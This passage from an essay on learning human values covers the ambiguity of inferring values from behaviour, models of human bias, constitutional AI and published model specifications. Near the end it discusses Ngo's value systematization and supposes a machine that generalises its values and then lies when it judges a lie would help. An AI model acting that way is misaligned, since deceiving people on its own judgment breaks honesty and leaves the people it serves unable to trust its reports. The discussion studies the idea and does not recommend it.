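|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | She takes the option she values more |
| −1 | 0 | She takes the option she values less |
| 0 | 0 | She calls, whatever she values |

All three explanations predict that she calls, and each can be extended to fit everything else she does, so watching more hands doesn't show which is right. But they have different consequences for a machine meant to give her what she values. Under the first, it should help her call; under the second, it should stop her; and under the third, it has no reason to do anything.

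Preferring simpler explanations doesn't necessarily rule out the silly ones. "Takes the option she values less" is about as short as "takes the option she values more", so simplicity can't reliably distinguish a person's values from their opposites. The third explanation is also short relative to the alternatives, because it needs only a description of her behaviour. Any pair of values and planner that generates her behaviour already contains such a description, so no pair can be much shorter than the third explanation.

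Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would consider reasonable is probably longer, because it has to say which acts are mistakes. In one experiment, people offered more for goods after thinking about an irrelevant number, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of their values would have to specify the size of this bias for each product. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined "reasonable".

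A critic could reply that if people's minds really do work by pursuing goals imperfectly, the reasonable explanation might also be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. The argument might also prove too much. A "law of nature" that just lists every event is only slightly longer than the shortest description of those events, yet we don't conclude that physicists can never find the real laws. One answer is that we need to separate a person's values from her mistakes to help her, though not to predict what she will do. The conjecture may well be wrong, but the problem of opposite values would remain even then.

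Extra assumptions can remove this ambiguity. Suppose Alice calls 73% of the time when she has this hand, and that her choices follow the formula used for the Moral Machine data, which makes people more likely to choose what they value more. Calling is then worth 1 more to her than folding, but only the difference is fixed, so the values could be 1 and 0, or 6 and 5. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, we can settle this if we know some way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every situation. If always folding is worth 0, calling is worth 1. But if we had assumed that she tends to choose what she values less, the same data would have given calling a value of −1.

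The result is therefore only as good as the assumption about how the person decides. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if the assumed model is wrong, the method still produces a definite reward function, which may not be the person's own. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who are still learning what works. They assume either that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero or that her choices approach a noisy version of the best ones. They prove that some methods are guaranteed to work under these assumptions, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

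A machine can also learn a model of people's mistakes. Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated agents with various biases. They measured how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would obtain by using the inferred values. Overall, learning the biases worked better than assuming perfect rationality, which failed when the agents were noisy, or assuming noisy rationality, which failed when they weren't. But learning the biases requires assumptions too. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this approach as starting from the idea that people are nearly rational, or from examples in which their values are already known.

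People routinely agree that a friend has made a mistake, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Designers could give a machine these assumptions, but they would then face Berker's problem about biased intuitions, because deciding which choices are mistakes requires judging what matters.

### Written principles

Developers of language models also state values in words. In Anthropic's method, constitutional AI, a model compares possible answers using written principles, and Anthropic uses the comparisons for training. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether one principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a list of specific ones. With the largest models of the time, the single principle produced harmless assistants that expressed no desire for power, although it didn't mention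 power. More detailed principles still gave better control over particular harms.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to write a short instruction, but it is weak evidence that human values are simple, because the model had already learned from an enormous amount of text what people think is good for humanity. A fair measure of description length would include that knowledge, just as it would include the list of goods behind "maximize the good".

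*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2024) works in the other direction, starting with people's choices between pairs of answers. A language model proposes principles that might explain the choices, and the method keeps a short list of them. The test is how many of the original choices a language model can reconstruct from the list. Here too, the model supplies much of the principles' meaning. Choices between chatbot answers also depend heavily on style, and different lists might reconstruct them equally well, just as the rules about pleasure and freedom fit the four ordinary lives equally well.

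Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has settled for a single principle. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is long and mostly favours judgment over rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation and may lead to bad results when followed rigidly. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions for cases where the stakes are high enough that predictability matters more. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, relies more on an order of authority, in which some rules bind everyone while users and developers can change many defaults. OpenAI explains that its general goals can conflict, so a model needs a way to resolve the conflicts. Both reasons resemble the case for Hare's everyday rules, and neither depends on how many basic values there are.

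A machine might also simplify its values without anyone asking it to. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls this value systematization in a 2023 essay of that name. An agent comes to see its earlier values as instances of a simpler, broader one, and may then revise them where they don't fit. Suppose a machine learns to be honest, obey instructions and prevent injuries, then starts to treat all three as ways of making people better off. It would behave as before in most cases, but it might lie when it thought a lie would help.

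Ngo's clearest evidence comes from people, such as those who begin with common-sense morality and become utilitarians. Karnofsky's essays describe a partial change of this kind, in which he kept his rules about honesty. These examples show that some reflective people systematize their values, but many others, including Ross, reflect just as carefully and don't. The experiment with one general principle is not an example of systematizing values, because the researchers chose the principle themselves.
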